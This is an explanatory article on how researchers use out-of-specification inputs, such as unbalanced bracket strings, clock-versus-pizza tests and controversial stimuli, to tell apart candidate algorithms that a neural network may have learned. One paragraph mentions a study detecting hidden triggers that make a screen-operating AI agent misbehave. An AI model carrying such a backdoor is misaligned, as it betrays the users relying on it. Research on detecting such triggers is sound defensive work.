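# Using out-of-specification inputs to identify which algorithm a neural network learned

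## What counts as an out-of-specification input

An out-of-specification input is one that a neural network's task description excludes or that its training never covered. Researchers use such inputs to work out which algorithm a trained network runs, because two algorithms can produce the same output on every ordinary input but different outputs on an out-of-specification one.

A network that has learned to tell well-formed strings of brackets from ill-formed ones accepts "(())", rejects "(()))", and classifies new strings like these correctly. At least two rules would produce these results. The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, in any order. The nested rule accepts a string only if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one and none is left open. The string "))((" distinguishes the two rules. The equal-count rule accepts it because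 it has two brackets of each kind, but the nested rule rejects it because its closing brackets have no earlier opening brackets to match.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a training set that fit two different rules. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The equal-count rule requires only that $o(n) = c(n)$. The nested rule also requires that $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$. Each of the 200,000 distinct training strings satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could classify all of them correctly using either rule, and of the 270 small networks in the study, some followed one rule and some the other. To make the ill-formed examples, the researchers picked brackets at random and discarded any string whose counts matched.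 Without that step, the training data would have included many strings like "))((", because roughly one in six random strings of 20 brackets has matching counts and bad nesting.

A task's *specification* defines which inputs are allowed and the right output for each. A *candidate algorithm* is a fully stated procedure that fits the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs and might be the one the network runs. A *separating input* is an input on which two candidate algorithms give different outputs, such as "))((" for the two bracket rules.

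### Functions and algorithms

A function pairs each input with an output, and an algorithm is a series of steps that computes the pairing. Many algorithms can compute the same function. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives the standard example of quicksort and mergesort. Quicksort splits a list around a chosen element and mergesort joins short sorted lists into longer ones, but both return the same sorted list. A neural network has a further level below the algorithm, its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Schiffman (2026) points out in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* that many settings of the weights can implement the same function.

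It is hard to say when two procedures are the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise criterion captures the intuitive idea. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers. A modern version divides one number by the other and keeps the remainder. An older version, closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Repeated subtraction is one way of doing division, so people can reasonably disagree about whether these are two algorithms or one algorithm described at two levels of detail.

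The task covers only positive numbers, and the two versions give the same output on every pair of them. An input outside the specification can distinguish the versions. If both are given 5 and 0, with 5 as the divisor, the dividing version divides 0 by 5, gets no remainder, and returns 5. The subtracting version subtracts 0 from 5, has 5 and 0 again, and never reaches an answer.

Sometimes two algorithms give the same output for every input, so no out-of-specification input can distinguish them. For example, a network could compute $2x + 2$ by doubling $x$ and then adding 2, or by adding 1 and then doubling. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (2025), Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters trained 100 tiny networks on this function with values from −50 to 50, and classified them by which related functions each later learned faster. By that measure, 54 networks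 resembled add-then-double, 13 resembled double-then-add, and the rest fitted neither. The networks' accuracy on values up to 600 did not predict their classification.

So a separating input can only distinguish algorithms that give different outputs somewhere in the wider range of inputs. The two bracket rules do, even though they agree on the training strings. But more than one algorithm can compute the nested rule. A network could keep its running tally from left to right or from right to left and give the same output on every string, so "))((" can't show which direction the network uses.

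### How a transformer reads and writes

Most of the networks in this field are transformers, which process a sequence of *tokens*. A token is one item from a fixed vocabulary. In the small synthetic tasks it is a bracket or a digit, and in a language model it is usually a piece of a word. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the architecture. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without the position vector, the network would have no information about order and could not distinguish "(())" from "))((".

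*Attention* then moves information between positions. For the position it is updating, the network computes a query vector $q$. For every position $t$ that it may draw on, it computes a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. The weight on position $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The weights add up to 1, and the result is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. An *attention head* is one copy of this mechanism with its own learned parameters. Transformers run several heads side by side in each layer, and one head may come to track something quite specific, such as the places where a bracket string goes wrong.

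Some transformers are classifiers. The bracket networks, for example, read the whole string and output a single classification at a marker after the last symbol. Other transformers write an answer one token at a time, predicting each token from the original input and the tokens already written. One task in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) is to read "12345+67890=" and write "080235" digit by digit. When the network predicts the 2, its input includes the 080 it has already written. An experimenter can therefore change those digits before the network continues, which is impossible with a classifier that gives only one output.

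### Training data and the specification

The *training distribution* is the process that generates the training examples, including how often it generates each kind. An *in-distribution input* is an input of the kind the network was trained on. Researchers usually test a trained network on in-distribution examples held back from training, which guards against little besides memorisation of the training examples.

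Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to convert a number between 0 and 999 to another base, from 2 to 30, and report one digit of the result. (In base 2, 13 is 1101, so the digit in the fours place is 1.) Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of number and base left out of training. Darade and Thorat conclude that the networks learned a reliable mapping within the trained range, but note that this does not prove the networks would remain accurate beyond it.

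A specification may cover only the range of the training data, or it may extend beyond it. The addition task above is "Add two 5-digit non-negative integers", which excludes six-digit numbers. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) defines a task as one description that holds for inputs of every size, such as "output 1 if all the symbols are 1". Under that kind of definition, a longer input is within the specification, however far it is from the training data. The choice of definition also affects what success means, because a large enough network could solve the task at any one fixed size with a lookup table.

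### Four kinds of input

The inputs in these experiments fall into four kinds. The table illustrates them with five-digit addition.

| Kind | Example | Does the specification exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid but rare | 55555+44445=, where every column carries | No |
| Out of range | 123456+654321= | Yes here; no if the task is to add numbers of any length |
| Corrupted | 12?45+67890=, or a partial answer of 08 changed to 09 | Usually |
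| Adversarial | A sum that a search program picked because the network gets it wrong | Depends on where the program searches |

*Valid but rare* inputs break no rule. They count as out-of-specification only in the looser sense, when training never covered the feature that makes them unusual. The bracket string "))((" is an example, although it was deliberately left out of training and would not otherwise have been rare. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports an accidental case in a restricted type of transformer whose computation can be converted into readable Python code. One program, trained to label each item in a list with the number of times it occurs, scored 100% on its sampled test set. Given a list of seven 4s, it answered six at every position. The list's symbols and length were allowed, but no training example had seven as an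 answer.

That case also shows how inferring an algorithm from outputs can go wrong. The code shows that the program counted seven correctly and failed only at the last step, because "7" was not among its possible answers. Someone who saw only the output would naturally guess that the program stops counting at six.

*Out-of-range* inputs are longer than the training inputs or contain larger values. *Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) tests length and value separately. In one of its length tests, networks trained on lists of 8 numbers were given lists of up to 1,024. Failure on longer inputs may reveal little about the algorithm a network applies to shorter ones. Some transformers, for example, learn a separate vector for each position up to a fixed maximum, so they cannot represent an input that exceeds it.

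*Corrupted* inputs have been damaged, for example by changing a symbol in the question. Such a change may or may not violate the specification. Replacing a digit in a sum with a question mark makes the sum meaningless, while replacing it with another digit only makes a different sum. Both kinds of change can show which symbols a prediction depends on. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), the network predicts two operators from a short row of symbols. Replacing the first two symbols changed its prediction of the first operator 62–74% of the time, and replacing the next two changed its prediction of the second 69–79% of the time.

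Damage to a partial answer is a clearer violation, because a correct run would never have produced those tokens. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add one to a binary number. With the lowest digit first, the procedure is to write a 0 for each 1 at the start of the number, then write a single 1, then copy the rest. A network could work out from the question where the copying begins, or it could look back over its own answer and start copying once a 1 appears there. If an early 0 in the partial answer is changed to a 1, these two methods would produce different continuations.

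*Adversarial* inputs are those that someone searched for or built to expose a particular weakness. The label describes how an input was chosen, so it can overlap with the others. Lee and colleagues' list of seven 4s, for example, is valid and rare, and they found it with an automated solver that searches for violations of the task's rules. Other adversarial inputs come from knowledge of a mechanism. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found that it counts characters, and then found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they call visual illusions. The boundary of the specification is hard to draw for a general language model, because there is no short task description to violate and outsiders seldom know everything in the training data.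 It is much easier to draw for small networks on synthetic tasks, which is where most of the evidence comes from.

### Identifying an algorithm, measuring robustness and detecting unusual inputs

Researchers also use abnormal inputs for purposes other than identifying an algorithm, and the same experiment can mean different things under each.

Research on *robustness* studies whether the network stays correct. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues describe and criticise a common version that requires the network to behave correctly throughout a small neighbourhood around a reference input. Hashemi and colleagues use a broader measure, which compares the network's expected error on a test distribution $D_{te}$ with that on the training distribution $D_{tr}$. If the errors are close, the network generalises from $D_{tr}$ to $D_{te}$.

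Identification compares the network's outputs with those each candidate algorithm would produce, so a wrong answer can be as useful as a right one. Li and colleagues define accuracy on their 1,000 held-out bracket strings by the nested rule, which rejects all of them, so a network that accepts them all scores 0%. That score is about as bad as possible for robustness, but we learn as much about the algorithm from it as from a score of 100%, because the equal-count rule accepts all of the strings. When an input strictly violates the specification, as a damaged partial answer does, the task may define no right output, so accuracy has no meaning, but the candidates' predictions can still differ.

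The two aims overlap. Hashemi and colleagues regard success on unseen magnitudes as the clearest evidence that a network has learned the rule rather than a lookup table of the inputs it saw. Such success is good evidence against a lookup table, but it is weaker evidence for a particular rule when several are still possible, because a high score rules out only the rules that would have failed the test.

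Detecting unusual inputs is less closely related, because it classifies the input rather than identifying the network's algorithm. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the problem for a trained image classifier as deciding whether an image drawn from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar sources came from the familiar one. A detector that worked perfectly on brackets would flag "))((" as unlike anything in training, but it wouldn't show whether the network counts brackets or tracks nesting.

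## Why perfect accuracy does not settle which algorithm was learned

Training changes a network's weights to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. What matters is the average loss over the training distribution, which for a network $f$ is

$$L(f) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(f(x), y(x))$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under the training distribution, $y(x)$ is the right output and $\ell$ is the loss on that one input. If $p(x) = 0$, the term for $x$ is zero whatever the network outputs. So two networks that differ only on such inputs have exactly the same average loss. More training examples can't break the tie, because none of them will ever be one of the inputs in question, and a held-out test set from the same distribution has the same gap. The string "))((" had probability zero in Li and colleagues' bracket data, which is why the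 equal-count rule and the nested rule both scored perfectly on it.

### A prompt with probability zero

Language models predict a string token by token. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) consider one trained on strings of the form $a^n b^n$, such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". Two rules define these strings: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no training string begins with it. The model can still satisfy the first rule by adding "bb" and stopping, which makes three of each letter.

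The usual measure of how well a model $q$ fits the data distribution $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly. It splits into one term for each prefix $s$ that a string might begin with:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\,|\,s)\big)$$

Each term compares the true and predicted distributions of the next token after $s$, weighted by the probability that a string begins with $s$. For "abaa" that weight is zero, and the data don't define a correct continuation. The network still produces an output, but the divergence is the same whether it writes "bb", stops at once or keeps writing a's. Reizinger and colleagues trained three transformers that reached the same minimal test loss but completed such prompts very differently.

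Most real datasets make unusual strings very rare without ruling them out. Algorithms that differ only on these strings therefore have different losses in principle, but the difference may be too small to matter. If one string in a million begins with a certain prefix, a large error of 5 units after that prefix adds only 0.000005 to the divergence. A test set of 10,000 strings would have a 99% chance of containing no such string.

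Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from a data distribution for which a perfectly fitted model has this ability. However small the tolerance, they can construct a second model that diverges from the data by no more than that but gives the wrong answer to the prompt. To do this, they swap the two most probable predictions that follow a few sequences. Long prompts are so improbable that the swap barely increases the divergence.

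### Candidates that agree on every input

Inputs like "))((" and "abaa" can't distinguish between algorithms that agree on every possible input, such as the two ways of computing $2x + 2$. The most studied example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On an ordinary clock, $p$ is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

In modular addition, a researcher can list every input. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used $p = 59$, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used $p = 23$ and mostly trained its networks on all 529 pairs, which leaves no unseen input within the specification. A perfect score on every pair completely establishes the function a network computes, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because at least two algorithms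 compute that function.

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The network represents $a$ by the point $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. When $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, the numbers are spaced like the hours on a clock face, 30° apart.

The *clock* procedure adds the two angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the angle for 1. A network can't read the angles directly, but it can get the same result by multiplying their cosines and sines, because $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$, with a similar formula for the sine.

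The *pizza* procedure avoids this multiplication by taking the midpoint of the two points:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoint for 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and the midpoint for 8 and 5 lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, so both sums are 1. The network approximates the doubling with absolute values, using $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. These networks can easily build absolute values from their units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

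Each procedure ends with a score for every possible answer $c$, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the right sum. The extra factor in the pizza score doesn't depend on $c$, so it changes how far apart the answers' scores are but not which answer scores highest. The exception is a pair directly opposite each other on the circle, such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre. The factor is then zero and all answers tie. Exact opposites don't occur when $p$ is odd, but near-opposites have scores close to zero. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of $k$, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

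### Telling the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that both had perfect accuracy. One had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the input and multiply the value vectors, so it could multiply. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention could only add. They used two measures to tell which procedure each transformer followed.

The first measure uses gradients, which describe how a score responds to a small change in each input vector. The pizza procedure uses only the sum of $E_a$ and $E_b$, so the same small change to either vector has the same effect. In the clock procedure, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. *Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients and is 100% when they always point the same way.

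The second uses the confidence factor. Let $L_{a,b}$ be the score of the right answer for the pair $a, b$. *Distance irrelevance* is

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_d \mathrm{std}(L_{i,i+d} \mid i)}{\mathrm{std}(L_{i,j} \mid i,j)}$$

where the numerator is the average spread of the scores among pairs with the same difference $d$, and the denominator is the spread among all pairs. A low value means that the difference between the two numbers largely determines the score, as the pizza formula predicts.

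| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The constant-attention network matches the pizza algorithm on both measures. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its number vectors, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$. The ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on this difference.

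The two procedures can give different answers if the length of one vector is doubled. For example, suppose the vector for 3 is doubled when computing 3 + 0 on a 12-hour clock. The clock procedure still gives 3, because doubling a vector doesn't change its angle. The pizza procedure gives 4, because the midpoint moves toward the longer vector. No pair of whole numbers produces a doubled vector, so this test requires access to the network's internals.

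Networks can also learn procedures other than the clock and the pizza. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect validation accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not work out those procedures in detail.

### Are they really two algorithms?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza have more in common than this comparison suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats both as implementations of one template, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets you recover a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the approximate version, each circle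 narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are neighbours on that circle. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle may be far apart on another, so a few circles together leave one answer. The number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of $p$.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded one of the original "clock" networks and one of the "pizza" networks, and found that the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed nearly the same flat disc in both. Adding two points on a circle produces such a disc, whereas the clock procedure should produce a circle. They also found that neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always distinguishes networks with constant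 attention from those with ordinary attention.

This is good evidence that the original contrast was too sharp, but the two kinds of network are not identical. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own tests, gradient symmetricity still differs strongly between them on average, and some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks respond directly to the sum $a + b$. Whether the networks learned two algorithms or two versions of one depends on the level of description, as with the two versions of Euclid's method, and the 3,481 answers cannot settle it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still cites the clock and the pizza as distinct algorithms and mentions the unified account alongside them.

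Access to the internals does not guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested two candidate algorithms with a form of activation patching, changing internal values and checking whether the output changed as it should under each algorithm. Both candidates passed perfectly, each at several places in the network.

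### Symbols that never appeared in training

An unseen input can distinguish two rules only if the network's response to it depends on what the network learned. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) proves that sometimes the response does not. Suppose a network learns that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. People shown these examples will usually say that YY is good and YZ is bad. They apply the rule that the two letters must match, which is an example of an *identity effect*.

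Let $L(D, w)$ be the rating that a learner trained on dataset $D$ gives to the word $w$. Let $\tau$ be a transformation of words, and let $\tau(D)$ be the dataset after applying $\tau$ to every word and keeping the labels. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The transformation leaves the data unchanged: $\tau(D) = D$.
2. Transforming both the data and the test word leaves the rating unchanged: $L(\tau(D), \tau(w)) = L(D, w)$.

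It follows that $L(D, \tau(w)) = L(D, w)$, so the learner gives $w$ and $\tau(w)$ the same rating. The proof is one line:

$$L(D, \tau(w)) = L(\tau(D), \tau(w)) = L(D, w)$$

For the letter task, let $\tau$ swap Y and Z in the second position and change nothing else. No training word contains either letter, so the first condition holds. The second depends on how the network receives its letters. In *one-hot* encoding, each letter is a list of 26 numbers with a single 1 in its own slot. Swapping Y and Z therefore swaps two slots, and a standard feedforward network, which passes its input through successive layers without attention, is not built to treat any slot differently from another. The slots for Y and Z contain 0 throughout training, so the examples provide no information for setting the weights attached to them. The network therefore cannot learn to rate YY above YZ. Because training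 starts from random weights, the equality strictly applies to the distribution of ratings over many training runs, and a single run may favour YY only by chance.

Results can change with the encoding. Brugiapaglia and colleagues found in experiments that networks partly generalised to new letters when the encoding was *distributed*, meaning that each letter is a pattern across several numbers and letters can share parts of their patterns. The training words and the rule were the same, so a wrong answer on YY may reflect the encoding more than how the network compares the letters it knows.

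The theorem need not apply to transformers. They use the same vector for a letter wherever it occurs, so attention can detect that two positions match even if training never adjusted that vector. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer can learn to classify strings of unseen symbols by how the symbols relate to each other. The proof requires many training examples with varied symbols and covers a simplified case in which only the final layer learns. They also proved that fully connected networks fail at this task no matter how much data they get, and that transformers with large embedding vectors fail when they have to output the unseen symbol itself.

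*To See the Unseen* (2026) found that training made the vectors of unused tokens collapse together, which hindered generalisation to those tokens. Its experiments were mostly on small transformers solving logic problems, but it also reports some evidence of the collapse in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. A tester who builds separating inputs from unused tokens may therefore be measuring this collapse rather than identifying the learned algorithm. Familiar symbols in an unfamiliar arrangement, like "))((", avoid this problem.

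### What decides between tied solutions

When the loss doesn't distinguish between solutions, which one a network learns depends on *inductive biases*, meaning whatever in the network and its training makes some solutions easier to reach than others. Architecture is one source of these biases. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously between their two designs. By their measures, networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention mostly learned the clock algorithm. The wider the networks, the stronger attention had to be for most of them to learn the clock algorithm.

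The random initial weights matter too. He et al. proved, for a simplified version of their networks, that the possible values of $k$ compete within each neuron during training. The value that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights wins, so a different random start can produce a different set of circles with the same answers.

Regularisation, which usually means a penalty on large weights, also favours some solutions over others. When He and colleagues held back some of the pairs, the network first memorised the rest. The penalty then gradually removed what was left of the memorised solution, and the network began to answer the held-back pairs correctly. Later bracket experiments showed that the training data can also affect which rule a network learns when several fit the data equally well.

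## How to build and score inputs that separate candidate algorithms

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a tester can work out which one a network follows in five steps:

1. List the candidate algorithms and write each one as a short program. Drop any that gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs.
2. Run the programs on many possible inputs, including out-of-specification ones, and keep the inputs on which their answers differ.
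3. Add *control inputs*, which are just as unusual but on which the candidates agree.
4. Write down each candidate's predictions, and decide how to score answers that match none of them, before running the network. Otherwise it is easy to find a rule that explains whatever came out.
5. Run the network and compare its answers with the predictions.

### An invented example

Suppose a network is trained only on lists of numbers in ascending order and learns to output the largest number in each. The largest number is always the last, so "return the maximum" and "return the last item" give the same output on every training list. The list [3, 9, 5] separates them, because its maximum is 9 and its last item is 5. Its length and numbers appeared in training, so only the order is new. A list like [3, 900, 5] would be a worse choice, since the network might fail simply because 900 never appeared in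 training.

An answer of 3 fits neither rule. It could be a simple error, or the network could be following a rule that nobody listed. One rule that is easy to miss is "read from the left and return the first item that is larger than the next one, or the last item if there is none". On an ascending list, this rule returns the last number, which is correct. On [3, 9, 5] it returns 9, as the maximum rule does. An answer of 9 would therefore count against the last-item rule but leave two candidates.

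| List | Maximum | Last item | First item before a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 5, 9] | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| [3, 9, 5] | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| [5, 3, 9] | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| [5, 3, 9, 7] | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The candidate algorithms never give three different answers on an ordering of three different numbers, but they do on three of the 24 orderings of four different numbers. A program that tries all 24 finds those three immediately.

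### Control inputs

If the network answers 5 to [3, 9, 5], it may be following the last-item rule, or it may be giving an unreliable answer because unsorted lists disrupt it. The list [5, 3, 9] is a control for this disruption because it is also unsorted and has the same three numbers, but both the maximum rule and the last-item rule give 9. If the network reliably answers 9 to lists like this one, disorder alone doesn't explain the 5. If it often fails on them, its answer to [3, 9, 5] is weak evidence for either rule.

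A control only works for candidates that agree on it. The list [5, 3, 9] separates the drop rule from the others, because the drop rule gives 5. No unsorted list of different numbers can be a control for all three rules, because the drop rule returns a number with a smaller one right after it, so it can't return the last item. The list [9, 3, 9] works but repeats a number, so the tester would also need ascending lists with a repeat, such as [3, 9, 9], to check that repetition alone causes no trouble.

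For more complicated inputs, it is less obvious what "equally unusual" means. *IDEA* (2026) addresses this problem in detecting hidden triggers that make a screen-operating AI agent misbehave. The first stage of its detector flags internal states far from normal, so a rare but harmless screen can also set it off. To check whether the full detector picks up more than rarity, the researchers sorted harmless and triggered steps into five bins by their distance from normal and compared alarm rates within each bin. A tester could match separating inputs and controls the same way.

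### Scoring the answers

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one candidate over another. It is the probability of the result under the first candidate divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a network that follows either the maximum rule or the last-item rule gives its own rule's answer to a separating list with probability 0.95, the other rule's answer with probability 0.01, and some other answer with probability 0.04. A single answer of 9 to [3, 9, 5] then favours the maximum rule by 0.95/0.01, or 95 to 1.

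If the results are independent, their ratios multiply. Suppose that on ten separating lists the network gives the maximum eight times and the last item twice. The combined ratio is

$$95^8 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{95}\right)^2 = 95^6 \approx 7.4 \times 10^{11}$$

Someone who initially thought the last-item rule was 1,000 times more likely than the maximum rule would end up favouring the maximum rule by more than 700 million to 1.

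But the ratio only compares the two rules, so it can be huge even when neither fits well. With these error rates, a network following the maximum rule would return the last item on two or more of ten lists only about 0.4% of the time, so the two exceptions are worth a closer look and may point to a third rule. An answer that fits neither rule, such as 3, doesn't change the ratio if both rules give it the same probability. But three or more such answers in ten would have a probability of only about 0.6% under either rule.

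The controls help set the error rates. If the network gets only 80% of the unsorted controls right, 0.95 is too high. With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.05, each result favors one algorithm by 16 to 1, and the same eight-to-two split gives odds of about 17 million to 1. Results are also weaker evidence when few outputs are possible, because a network that accepts or rejects strings at random will match any given rule half the time.

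### Similar inputs tend to fail together

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the network's errors on different lists are independent. A trained network usually gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so the 0.95 mostly describes the tester's uncertainty about which lists the network gets wrong. Whatever makes it fail on [3, 9, 5] may well make it fail on [2, 8, 4] too.

Suppose the eight lists that favoured the maximum rule all had the largest number in the middle, and the other two had it first. If lists of the same shape always succeed or fail together, the ten answers count as only two independent results, one favouring each rule. The combined ratio is then 95 × 1/95 = 1, which favours neither rule, whereas treating all ten answers as independent gave about 700 billion to 1.

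Real errors are rarely correlated that perfectly, but the multiplied figure is an upper limit that tests on similar inputs won't reach. The tester can reduce the problem by varying the length of the lists and the position of the largest number, and counting each family of similar lists once. To find out what other networks would have learned from the same data, the tester has to train several from different random starts, as Li and colleagues did with brackets.

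### Networks between two candidates

An eight-to-two split might also come from a network that mixes two rules. Park, Lubana and colleagues found such mixtures in small transformers in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024). They generated sequences of 512 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of ten, using tables that give the probability that one symbol follows another. Each training set used a fixed collection of 4 to 2,048 tables, and the network had to predict the next symbol.

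The researchers wrote down four candidate algorithms. Two of them count single symbols in the sequence so far, and the other two count adjacent pairs. In each case, one version uses the counts to find similar tables among those from training, and the other predicts directly from the counts. Two tests separate them:

- **Shuffling the sequence.** This keeps the counts of single symbols but scrambles the pairs, so it should mainly affect a network that relies on pairs.
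- **Using a new table.** The network receives a sequence from a table it has never seen. If it relies on remembered tables, its predictions should be closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of random tables. The random set is a control, since any prediction will be fairly close to something in a large enough collection.

Together, the tests sorted the networks into four groups. Park and colleagues then compared the networks' predicted probabilities with those of each candidate algorithm, which supported this grouping. Comparing probabilities is more informative than comparing only the top answers, because two algorithms can give the same top symbol different probabilities.

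Near the boundaries between groups, a weighted average of the four candidates described the networks better than any single candidate, with an almost perfect fit. In a run with 64 tables, the largest weight moved from the candidate that counts single symbols to the one that counts pairs, and after about 1,000 training steps it began to shift towards the one that remembers tables. So the best description of a network can depend on when its training stopped. A good fit to the outputs doesn't prove that the network runs several procedures and averages them, although the researchers also found some preliminary evidence of the candidates inside the network.

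### Searching for disagreement

A tester can try every ordering of a short list, but not every image. In *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019), a program searches for images on which two candidates disagree. The unknown system in this case was human vision, and the candidates were nine neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. To find an image that network A sees as a 7 and network B sees as a 3, the program maximises

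$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7),\ 1 - p_A(3),\ p_B(3),\ 1 - p_B(7)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that A assigns to a 7 being in image $x$. The score is high only if both networks are confident and they disagree. For example, if A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 7, the score is 0.7. The researchers required at least 0.75. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score.

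Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test images. The networks disagreed little or not at all on the ordinary images, so those images were of little use for choosing between the networks. When both networks had learned only to attach labels to images, people often saw neither digit, which counts against both candidates, like the answer of 3 in the list example. A network that models what images of each digit look like matched human judgments best, but no candidate fully explained them.

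*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared this approach with other ways of choosing inputs. The candidates were six networks with the same architecture but different training, and each had to predict how dissimilar two faces look to people. Pairs of faces chosen to make the networks disagree singled out a best candidate, while random pairs and systematically varied pairs did not. The paper uses accuracy on the chosen pairs to compare models, not as an absolute score, because the pairs were picked to make differences look large.

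Searching for disagreement doesn't require a written list of rules. Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, used a committee of networks to recover the weights of a hidden network that they could only query. The committee members had the same architecture as the hidden network but different random starting weights. In each round, the researchers:

1. adjusted a batch of inputs by gradient descent to make the members' outputs disagree as much as possible;
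2. queried the hidden network on those inputs;
3. trained the committee on the answers.

The first measure of disagreement could be increased just by making all the outputs larger. Dividing each output vector by the sum of its absolute values fixed this, so that [1, 3] and [10, 30] count as the same answer.

Using 550,000 committee-chosen queries, the method recovered all of a network's roughly 100,000 weights and biases to within 0.00005. The same number of random queries left a largest error of more than 3, even though the average error was below 0.01. The original training images also did poorly, with a largest error of 1.06, but there were only 60,000 of them. The method also worked on a network with about 1.6 million weights and biases. However, it requires knowing the architecture, and some runs failed. It also failed when all the committee members started close to the hidden network's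 initial weights, because they were too similar for their disagreements to identify useful queries.

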